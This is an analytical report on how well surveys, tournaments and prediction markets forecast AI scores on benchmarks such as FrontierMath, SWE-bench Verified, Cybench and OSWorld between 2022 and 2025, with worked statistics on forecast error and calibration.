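# How well forecasters predicted AI scores on reasoning and agent benchmarks, 2023 to 2026

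## How forecasts of benchmark scores are made, resolved and judged

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A forecast of a benchmark score predicts the best result that any AI will have achieved by a set date, usually the last day of a year. Unlike most arguments about the pace of AI, a prediction of 60% on a named test by 31 December can be checked once the date has passed. Surveys, expert panels and forecasting websites have gathered such predictions regularly since 2022. After the date, an organiser finds the best score and publishes the resolution, which is the official answer under rules written in advance.

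### The tests

Some benchmarks consist of questions with known answers. In others, called agentic benchmarks, the AI uses tools such as a command line or a mouse over many steps, and a program then checks the outcome. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks for a desktop computer with ordinary applications, each with a script that checks the state of the machine at the end. Humans completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best AI at the time completed 12%. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 "capture the flag" challenges from security competitions, in which a player exploits a flaw in a system to retrieve a secret string. The fastest human teams took from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours, depending on the challenge.

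Mathematics and programming contests supply the hardest questions with checkable answers. Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, says on its current page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The group corrected 135 problems and dropped 12 more in June 2026, so scores from before and after that month come from somewhat different tests. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) sorts contest problems by the rating at which a human has an even chance of solving them. Its Hard tier starts above a rating of 3000, which more than 99.9% of contestants don't reach, and none of the models tested solved a Hard problem.

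A benchmark's first scores can also be low because of how its questions were chosen. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) was designed to succeed exams on which models already scored above 90%. It excluded any question that AI could answer at the time (University of Sydney, 2026), and OpenAI's o1 scored 8% at launch. Filtering like this pushes the first scores towards zero, so forecasters should expect some early rise simply because new models fail on different questions.

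| Measure | What it contains | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 338 original problems in advanced mathematics (since June 2026) | Percentage with the right final answer |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 problems from real Python software projects | Percentage of repairs that pass the project's own tests |
| Cybench | 40 professional capture-the-flag challenges | Percentage solved without hints |
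| OSWorld | 369 everyday tasks on a desktop computer | Percentage completed |
| RE-Bench | 7 open-ended machine-learning engineering problems | Average score: 0 for the starting code, 1 for an expert's reference solution, and more than 1 for beating it |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 584 programming-contest problems at launch, in three tiers | Percentage solved, by tier |
| ARC-AGI | Puzzles on coloured grids, where the solver infers a rule from a few examples | Percentage solved |
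| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert questions across dozens of subjects | Percentage answered correctly |
| METR's time horizon | 228 software tasks with an estimated human completion time | Length of task that an AI completes half the time |

The time horizon needs more explanation, because its unit is human working time. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, had engineers attempt its tasks against the clock and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it lacked usable timings and relied on an expert's value, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report. METR then fits a curve for each AI:

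log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, and α and β are numbers fitted to the AI's record. The left side is zero when p = ½, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates o3's at around 110 minutes.

### What a question settles in advance

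A question needs more than a test and a deadline before anyone can resolve it. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the AI 2025 survey, which also gave respondents a short description of each test, how well humans do on it, and the baseline, which is the best AI score so far.

How a question resolves depends heavily on which systems count. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, a betting market on the survey's own question, uses the survey's rules. An AI may use tools and scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it run commands and see the results. It may not have a systematic advantage over the human comparison group or use more computing power than a human's wages for the same work would buy. If seeing the answers in training improved a model's score, the organisers can adjust or disqualify that score.

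The number of attempts matters as much. Pass@1 is success on a single attempt, and pass@k is success on at least one of k attempts. An AI with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. For whole benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cites some evidence that pass@k rises in proportion to the logarithm of k. Binksmith and colleagues did not accept a 71.7% score on SWE-bench Verified for o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open, because they believed it was the best of five attempts. A working engineer could not pick out the successful attempt without the tests that decide whether a repair is correct. On RE-Bench they accepted the best of 128 half-hour attempts, because the whole run cost less than paying human experts for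 a comparable result.

Human and AI costs are hard to compare because humans and AIs solve different problems. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* sets out the procedure that the 2026 edition of the survey uses. The problems are ranked by what a human would charge to solve them. If the AI solves N% of them, its spending limit is the total price of the cheapest N%, plus the price of the most expensive of those for each problem it failed. Suppose a human would charge $10, $20 and so on up to $100 for ten problems, and the AI solves six. The cheapest six total $210 and the four failures add $60 each, so the AI's run may cost up to $450. Without a limit of this kind, a laboratory could raise its score by spending more. *Superhuman isn't well specified* reports that o3 used 5.7 billion tokens (fragments of words) to score 87.5% on 100 ARC-AGI puzzles,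 and gives about 64% for an average crowd worker.

Someone also has to decide which measurement counts. Traders on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* argued at length over whether to count a 32% score that OpenAI had reported from its own set-up. By one trader's account, Epoch AI's run of the same model had scored less than half that. The rules made the survey's organisers the source, which left them to settle the dispute. Eli Lifland, one of the organisers, decided how questions resolved and chose the scoring method, and for that reason stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. The 2026 rules give Lifland further discretion. A model released before the deadline but tested after it may count, and if METR replaces its task suite with a clear successor, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* resolves on the new one.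 The rules also can't guarantee that measurement will continue, and Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's plot ended with a model from May 2026.

Even the baseline given to forecasters can be wrong. Respondents to the 2025 survey read that the best Cybench score was 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured o1 at 45%. Binksmith and colleagues did not know this at the time.

### From many forecasts to one number

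A forecaster's median is the value they think the result is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The usual group forecast is the median of these individual medians. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses this method. If five people's medians are 40, 45, 50, 70 and 95, the group forecast is 50, whereas the mean would be 60. One extreme forecast has little effect on the group median, but the median can hide a split between two camps. It is also less reliable for small groups, and each benchmark question on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* drew only 8 to 15 people. Prediction markets such as Manifold give a probability for each range of scores, and the median lies in the range where the running total passes 50%.

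Many surveys also ask for an 80% interval, a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true value. Coverage is the share of these ranges that did contain it, and over many questions it should be about 80%. Lower coverage means that the ranges were too narrow or in the wrong place, and higher coverage means that they were too wide. For Cybench in 2025, Epoch AI found coverage of 70% across 130 intervals. That is less evidence than it seems, because all 130 were checked against the same result. If the best score had been ten points lower, many of them would have been right or wrong together. Coverage is informative when it stays close to 80% across benchmarks whose scores don't all rise and fall together.

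### Two measures of error

The simplest error is the forecast minus the result, F − A, in percentage points. A negative number is an underprediction and a positive one an overprediction. But ten points is a small miss when a score has risen by sixty and a bad one when it has risen by twelve. The gain ratio takes the size of the rise into account:

r = (F − B) / (A − B)

B is the baseline, so r is the predicted gain divided by the actual gain. If the score rose, r below 1 means underprediction and r above 1 means overprediction. For example, if a test had a baseline of 20, a forecast of 50 and a result of 60, the error would be −10 points. The predicted gain would be 30 and the actual gain 40, so r would be 30/40 = 0.75.

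Subtracting 1 from both sides gives r − 1 = (F − A) / (A − B). The distance of r from 1 is the error in points divided by the actual gain, so a small gain magnifies any miss. A disputed baseline can therefore change r a lot. If the best score at the time of the invented forecast turned out to be 45 rather than 20, the error would still be −10 points, but r would drop to 5/15, or 0.33, and a decent forecast would look poor. With a forecast of 70, the same correction would raise r from 1.25 to 1.67. This problem arises with Cybench, where the baseline could be 35% or 45%, and with SWE-bench Verified, where Epoch AI's table of results lists both 55% and o3's 71.7% as starting points, even though Binksmith and colleagues had refused the o3 score. In such cases, it is fairest to compute r from both baselines and check whether the verdict changes.

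A similar problem arises near a test's ceiling. If the best Cybench score were 90%, the forecast 95% and the result 92.5%, r would be 5/2.5 = 2, which looks like a gross overprediction. But each of the 40 challenges is worth 2.5 points, so solving one more would have brought the result to 95% and r to exactly 1. The error in points misleads in the opposite direction, making forecasts look too good, because no forecast can be far too low when little room is left above the baseline. Once scores are close to the ceiling, the test is saturated, and neither measure is much use for judging forecasting skill. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in its own suite, where relatively few tasks are still too hard for the newest models.

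Time horizons grow by multiplication, so it is fairer to measure forecast errors in doublings than in hours. If the baseline is 1 hour, the forecast 4 hours and the result 16 hours, the formula gives r = 3/15 = 0.2 in hours. In doublings, forecasters expected two and got four, so r = 0.5. Doublings also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equal in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

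### Underprediction up to 2023, and the arrival of reasoning models

Most forecasts that resolved up to 2023 were too low. The standard examples are MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. In a 2021 contest commissioned by the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt, forecasters expected the best MATH score to be about 13% by mid-2022, but Google's Minerva model reached 50%. They also underestimated the best MMLU score by about ten points. Judging a forecast requires knowing when it was made, because later revisions can hide early underestimates. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), a Metaculus question opened in December 2021, shows a community forecast of 95% and a result of 94.8%, but forecasters could keep revising until the question closed in January 2025, when the answer was all but known.

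In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a long chain of steps before it answers. *LiveCodeBench Pro* reports scores for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its ordinary model V3, which were built on the same base. R1 solved 56% of the Easy problems and 10% of the Medium ones, while V3 solved 13% of the Easy problems and none of the Medium ones. Neither solved any Hard problems. R1 wrote about 16 times as much text per problem as V3. Reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet less, doubling its Easy score to 37% but leaving its Medium score at 1.4%.

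Forecasts that extended the trend from earlier models could now be wrong within weeks, as when o3 raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24% in December 2024. Scores also depended heavily on how much computing power a laboratory was willing to use for each answer, so the rules on cost mattered more. The effect on agentic tests was much less clear. In Zhang and colleagues' first Cybench runs, neither o1-preview nor any of three ordinary models solved, without hints, a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought the pace might have quickened since 2024.

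Forecasters at the end of 2024 had reason to predict higher scores than their predecessors had, because earlier forecasts had tended to be too low and a new kind of model had appeared. They could still have raised their forecasts too little, or overreacted to o3 and raised them too much, and the same correction might not have suited both mathematics and agent benchmarks.

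## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: 2022 forecasts that resolved by 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, about two years before OpenAI released o1-preview. About half of the 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. Some of the 172 questions ran as far ahead as 2100, but 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts on those 38 with the outcomes.

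### Four months of forecasts and arguments

Over four stages, participants made forecasts, joined teams, and revised their numbers and written reasons after discussion. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes prizes for good written arguments. Participants could also earn money for accurate forecasts of near-term events. For questions too distant to check, the organisers rewarded people for guessing what other participants would predict, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 commentary.

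Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the experts' nor the superforecasters' arguments materially changed the other group's views on threats to humanity. In forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, the spread of the superforecasters' medians shrank by 38% over the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%.

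Hadshar counts nine AI experts on that question and more than 30 superforecasters. *The Extinction Tournament* quotes the account of Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise but dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. With expert groups this small, two or three people could shift the group's figure considerably.

*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* explains that each participant forecast a quantity, such as a test score, by giving five numbers: the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. The forecaster thinks there is only a 5% chance that the actual score will be higher than the 95th percentile. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

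### The odds given to what happened

Four of the resolved AI questions concerned tests of ability. Three were about the best scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. The fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for secondary-school students. Systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to these outcomes.

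| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For a test score, the probability most plausibly means the chance of a result at least as high as the real one, since the chance of any exact score is tiny. A forecaster whose median was exactly right would have given that a 50% chance. All six benchmark figures are below 50%, so both groups' forecasts were too low on all three tests, though by very different amounts. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY is close to 50%, while the superforecasters' 7.2% on MMLU means they thought a score that high was very unlikely.

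The Olympiad figures have to be judged differently, because they are probabilities of a yes-or-no event, winning gold by a given date. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 8.6% should happen about one time in twelve, so a single gold medal doesn't prove the experts wrong. It is still evidence for the experts' forecast over the superforecasters', because the experts gave gold nearly four times the probability.

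The four results were related, because better language models raised scores on all of these tests. Anyone who underestimated the models in general was likely to be low on every question. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, but this would be the joint chance of the four results only if they were independent.

### Probabilities and errors in points

Unlike an error in points, the probability a forecaster gave to a result depends on how sure they were. Suppose two people both expect a score of 80% and the result is 90%, so each misses by 10 points. If their forecasts are bell curves with standard deviations of 5 and 15 points, the first person gave a score of 90% or more a 2.3% chance and the second gave it 25%.

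A milder case of this occurred on MATH. Jacob Steinhardt, who had commissioned the 2021 contest, made forecasts at about the same time as the tournament's participants. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) reports that the AI experts' median for 2024 was 80% and his was 80.7%, but their 95th percentile was 95% and his was 97.5%. By August 2023 the Metaculus community gave the score a 15% chance of exceeding the experts' 95th percentile and a 7% chance of exceeding Steinhardt's.

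The experts' median forecast of 80% was 14.8 points below the best MATH score at the end of 2024, which was 94.8% on Barnett's separate Metaculus question. The best score in July 2022 was 50.3%, so the experts expected about two-thirds of the rise, a gain ratio of (80 − 50.3) / (94.8 − 50.3), or 0.67. This estimate of their error is rough because accounts of the tournament differ on the exact deadline for its benchmark questions, and Steinhardt gives only the year 2024. An earlier deadline within 2024 could only make the miss smaller.

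These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 21.4% in the table. If the experts' 95th percentile was 95%, they should have given a score of 94.8% or more a probability only slightly over 5%. The official result may have been lower than 94.8%, or the institute may have averaged individual probabilities, in which case a few bullish experts can pull the group's figure well above the typical member's. For example, if five experts gave an outcome probabilities of 2%, 4%, 5%, 30% and 60%, their median would be 5% but their average would be about 20%.

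### Why the forecasts were low

Superforecasters' first-stage forecasts were very low, with a 95th percentile of 55% for the MATH score in 2024. Google's Minerva result came out in July 2022, around when those forecasts were due. Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters failed to anticipate Minerva, though some may have run out of time. He thinks the experts may have done better simply because they heard about the result soon enough.

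Participants could correct this in the later stages, and some of them knew about the large misses of the 2021 contest. One forecaster wrote of that contest, "I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress". The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts substantially, but they were still too low.

The superforecasters probably underestimated the scores partly because they expected too little spending on training. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but *The Extinction Tournament* reports a leak that GPT-4 cost $63 million. GPT-4 set the mid-2023 records of 86.4% on MMLU and, after further training on mathematics, 69.6% on MATH. Steinhardt attributes the MMLU gain mainly to scaling up.

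According to McCluskey, many superforecasters also suspected that recent progress was hype like the hype that had led to earlier disappointments. This suspicion was reasonable for a generalist, given the long record of overstated claims about AI, but it was wrong in 2022.

Laboratories had already made some of the progress that forecasters failed to predict, but had not announced it. One participant wrote in a comment on Steinhardt's post that they had stayed out of the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Everyone else who forecast the best public score in 2024 was partly guessing what laboratories had already built.

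Underprediction was common in 2022, but better forecasts were possible with public information, at least over a shorter period. In July 2022 Steinhardt predicted the best MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. The MATH forecast was slightly too high, with the result at its 41st percentile, and the MMLU forecast was somewhat too low, with the result at its 66th. The Metaculus community did about as well.

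### Accuracy across all 38 questions

Across all topics, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

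Parity overall is compatible with the experts' clear lead on AI, because AI was only one topic among several. It is harder to say what the lead means. Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters in climate technology, and there it made their forecasts worse:

| Measure in 2024 | Result | Domain experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $7.50 per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 |
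| CO₂ captured directly from the air | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes |

Superforecasters and experts both expected hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was. Superforecasters overestimated carbon capture by a factor of 32, and experts by a factor of 60. The panel underestimated AI but overestimated two technologies that depend on building expensive physical plants, so it didn't underestimate technology in general. Specialists may expect their own field to move fast, which would explain both results even though the AI and climate experts were largely different people. In this period, that expectation would have made only the AI specialists' forecasts more accurate.

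Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between experts and superforecasters did. The median was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, because their separate mistakes partly cancelled out. But a median can't remove a mistake that most of the group shares, so it didn't correct the AI forecasts.

The institute also compared participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one that predicted no change from the current value and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. The group median showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

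The comparison pools all the topics, so it doesn't show that simple trend extrapolation would have predicted AI progress better than the 169 people did. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change does well on both, while a person who gives a rare event a 5% chance scores slightly worse each time it doesn't happen. If a rule beat the forecasters by one point on each of 34 such questions and lost to them by five points on each of four AI questions, it would still finish 14 points ahead.

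On the AI questions, the no-change rule must have done badly. In July 2022, it would have predicted a MATH score of about 50% for 2024, roughly 44 points below Barnett's figure and three times the experts' error. It would also have predicted no gold medal at the Olympiad. The trend rule is harder to judge because its forecast depends on which points define the trend. MATH's best score had jumped from 7% to 50% in a single step. A straight line through those two points would have passed 100% within months, while a line fitted to the years before Minerva would have stayed far too low. The pooled result doesn't show whether a sensible trend line would have beaten the panel on AI.

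### A horizon that reasoning models interrupted

Reasoning models arrived in the roughly three years between the first forecasts and the Olympiad gold, and nobody in 2022 could have known about o1. But the benchmark forecasts already looked low before those models arrived, so they probably don't fully explain the misses. In August 2023, more than a year before o1-preview, the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would pass the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would pass theirs. Both chances would have been about 5% if those percentiles had been well placed. The community gave chances of 15% and 30% that the scores would pass the experts' 95th percentiles.

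Reasoning models better explain the Olympiad result, because the systems that reached gold standard in 2025 were reasoning models. But Google DeepMind had already reached silver standard in July 2024, before o1-preview came out. A forecaster in 2022 could have given gold by 2025 a probability above 2.3% without foreseeing the particular method, by allowing more for methods that nobody had thought of yet.

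When a score ends up higher than a forecast with a single distant deadline, it is hard to tell whether steady progress was faster than people expected or one invention lifted the score near the end. The forecasts closed in October 2022, so they don't show how people responded to reasoning models. The institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so the results don't settle which group to trust about the distant future.

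The next group of questions resolves in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and AI experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends getting quicker feedback through frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. The institute has since set up a monthly panel. The AI 2025 survey looked about one year ahead, and its forecasters had already seen o1 and, in many cases, the first results from o3.

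## The AI 2025 survey and its overall result

In late 2024, people who followed AI disagreed about whether larger models still brought large improvements and whether human-level AI was near. AI Digest, a website of AI explainers and demonstrations, and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, set up the AI 2025 survey to record predictions before the 2025 results came in. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues had 421 respondents after filtering the data.

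### Questions and respondents

Five of the survey's eleven questions asked for the best score on a benchmark by 31 December 2025. Four asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in areas such as cybersecurity. The other two were about AI companies' revenue and the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem. People could skip any question, and between 345 and 380 answered each benchmark question.

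The organisers picked benchmarks related to AI research because they wanted to track a particular view of the future, in which AI automates that research and capabilities then surge. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with them, considers the link to AI research clear for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, which involve a lot of coding. It considers the link more debatable for OSWorld and FrontierMath. The results are weak evidence of how well forecasters would predict scores on other kinds of tests, such as those of legal or medical knowledge.

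AI Digest found most respondents through its posts on X and its monthly newsletter. A few well-known AI researchers published their forecasts during the survey, and Binksmith and colleagues think some of these researchers' followers may have taken part. Any respondent who started from one of the published forecasts would have shared its errors.

Most respondents were early in their careers. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but only about 15% had more than five years. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of respondents expected it by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

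Unlike the 2022 tournament, the AI 2025 survey included everyone who answered its invitation, which mainly reached people who already thought AI would change the world soon.

### Medians and results

The table compares the survey's median forecasts with the results and the forecasts of small groups on Metaculus as they stood on 22 February 2025, a month after the survey closed. The last column gives the gain ratio, which is below 1 when the survey's median was too low.

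| Benchmark | Baseline | Survey median | Metaculus median (forecasters) | Result | Survey's gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.25 (12) | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 89.3% (12) | 80.9% | 1.27, or 1.77 from a baseline of 71.7% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 70.3% (8) | 82% | 0.57, or 0.46 from a baseline of 45% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 70.8% (10) | 72.6% | 0.74 |
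| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 65.7% (15) | 40.7% | 0.98, or 0.96 from a baseline of 24% |

The survey's median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and RE-Bench. It was 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low on OSWorld and 20 points too low on Cybench. Across the four tests scored in percentages, the average miss was about 10 points. A forecast of no change from the baselines would have missed by 40 points on average, or by 28 using the higher baselines for the three tests that have two. By that standard the respondents did well, since they predicted most of the rise.

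Two of the results in the table are less certain than they appear. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better. The OSWorld result was 66.3% when Epoch AI wrote its analysis but was later updated to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

The Metaculus forecasters predicted higher scores than the survey's median on all five tests. This made them more accurate on Cybench and OSWorld, but their FrontierMath forecast was 25 points too high. Their average error on the four percentage tests was about 12 points, slightly larger than the survey's.

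The Metaculus group had an extra month of news, which didn't always help. On Metaculus' question *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st*, five forecasters had a median of 79.8% on 21 December 2024, about one point below the eventual result. Two months later the group had grown to twelve and its median had risen to 89.3%. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team ran the same question on Metaculus from 9 to 17 February 2025, and its ten forecasters finished even higher, at 94.2%. The middle half of their combined forecast ran from 90.5% to 96.9%, a fairly narrow range that lay entirely above the result.

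The extra month doesn't explain the smaller group's better forecast on Cybench. On Metaculus' *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* (2024), eight forecasters predicted 70.3% as of 20 December, while the survey was still open, and the forecast was the same in February. With such a small group, the difference from the survey may be due to chance.

Metaculus users could also revise their forecasts during 2025. Their median forecast for OSWorld had barely moved by 18 June, when it was 72.3% among 11 people, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024). Their latest Cybench estimate is 82.6%, within a percentage point of the result, but by then users could have seen most of the year's scores.

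### Coverage of the 80% intervals

Respondents could add an 80% interval to each median, but fewer than 40% of those who answered a benchmark question gave a valid one. Epoch AI reports how many of these intervals contained the result.

| Benchmark | Respondents | Valid 80% intervals | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 380 | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 378 | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 345 | 130 | 70.0% |
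| OSWorld | 352 | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 353 | 132 | 76.5% |

Overall, about 557 of the 684 intervals (81%) contained the result. This looks like nearly perfect calibration, and it is evidence against the idea that respondents were badly overconfident about benchmarks. Even on Cybench, where the median forecast missed by 20 points, most of the intervals included the result.

The coverage figure for OSWorld may be too high. If Epoch AI calculated it from the earlier result of 66.3%, coverage would probably be lower for the updated result of 72.6%, which is further from most people's forecasts.

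On FrontierMath, the median forecast was within a point of the result, but nearly a quarter of individual forecasters' ranges missed it. Forecasts varied widely, partly because some people answered before OpenAI announced o3 and others afterwards, but those that were too high and too low balanced out in the median.

Group coverage is also weak evidence of whether any one person is well calibrated. Suppose half the respondents gave ranges wide enough to always contain the result, and the other half gave narrow ranges that contained it 60% of the time. Group coverage would be 80%, although nobody was calibrated. Each respondent gave at most five benchmark ranges, too few to tell the two kinds of respondent apart. Even a perfectly calibrated person would have only a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of all five ranges containing the result, assuming the questions were independent. Respondents who gave ranges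 may also have thought harder about their uncertainty than the majority who didn't.

### The leaderboard

The organisers ranked 413 people by score. Scores ranged from about −6 to 2, with higher being better, according to Epoch AI's analysis, which does not give the formula. Average scores were close to zero.

A logarithmic rule that compares each person with the crowd would produce this pattern. It would give each forecaster a score of ln(p/q), where p is the probability they gave to the actual result and q is the probability the crowd gave it. Someone who gave the result twice the crowd's probability would score 0.69, and someone who gave it a hundredth of the crowd's probability would score −4.6. If the organisers used something similar, forecasters reached the top by being less wrong than other people and avoiding confident mistakes.

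This would help explain how Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third despite judging in her own review that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. A forecast that was too high could still be closer than most. On Cybench, for example, a forecast of 90% would have been 8 points too high, while the survey's median was 20 points too low.

Cotra's rank is more impressive because she registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement. The AI Futures Project gives separate ranks for the 138 people who forecast before o3 and the 275 who forecast after it. Thomas Larsen, one of its staff, came 16th overall and 14th in the later group. So of the 15 people ahead of him, 13 had forecast after o3 and only two, including Cotra, had forecast before it. If the announcement had made no difference, about five of the 15 would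 have come from the earlier group.

Two of Larsen's colleagues also did well. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, and Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall but 8th among those who forecast before o3. The AI Futures staff beat other forecasters by the most on Cybench and public concern about AI. Vollmer's weakest benchmark forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen's and Kokotajlo's were for RE-Bench. All three forecasts were too high. These are only the staff who agreed to be named, so they may not be typical of the group. Peter Wildeford, who regularly places near the top of forecasting contests, came 14th.

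Some of the top places must also be due to luck. If 413 people each guessed the outcome of five coin tosses, about 13 would get all five right. The forecasters had more information than people guessing coin tosses, and the leaderboard may have used more than five questions, but one year's ranking is still weak evidence that Cotra or Vollmer would finish near the top again.

Respondents' views on the longer term made little difference to their accuracy. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmarks, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059. A t-test gave p = 0.39, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 39% of the time if the two groups were equally accurate. The test could easily have missed a small real difference, but the observed gap is tiny compared with the range of scores on the leaderboard.

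People with shorter timelines tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, which would have helped them on Cybench and OSWorld and hurt them on SWE-bench Verified. These effects may have roughly cancelled out, which would explain the near-tie. People can also agree about next year's scores but disagree about the next decade. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is several decades away. A main difference between them is how closely they think benchmark scores track progress towards it.

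The survey gives little support to an arrival date of 2030. The AI Futures Project suggests that, "naively", accurate benchmark forecasts from a group with a median arrival date of 2030 indicate that AI is roughly on track for that year. But respondents who expected a later arrival were just as accurate, so the same reasoning would also put AI on track for their later dates.

### Were the forecasters about right?

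The AI Futures Project concluded that the group forecast was "about right on benchmarks", and Epoch AI reached much the same conclusion. That is a fair description of these five forecasts, though slightly generous about the ones for Cybench and OSWorld. The results are much weaker evidence that forecasters had stopped underpredicting AI in general.

With the baselines in the table, the five gain ratios average 0.90, so the predicted rise was on average 90% of the actual rise. (Using the higher baselines where there are two, the average is 0.97.) The ratios range from 0.57 to 1.27. Treating them as five independent observations gives a standard error of 0.12 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.57 to 1.23. Five results are therefore too few to tell whether forecasters were unbiased, moderately overpredicted, or underpredicted as much as the AI experts did in their 2022 MATH forecast,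 which had an estimated ratio of 0.67 (see above).

The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the tests aren't independent. Epoch AI notes that models which do well on one test tend to do well on the others, perhaps because the tests draw on the same general ability. Binksmith and colleagues also found that people who gave a high forecast on one question mostly gave high forecasts on others. If the errors on n tests have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent errors. With five tests and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5/3, or about 1.7. The actual correlation could be lower, since some of the 2025 forecasts were too high and others too low, but one set of five errors isn't enough to estimate it reliably.

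All five forecasts also cover the same year, and a group that expected the same rapid progress every year would look skilful in any year when progress happened to be that fast. The same respondents were less accurate about revenue, which also depends on AI progress. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

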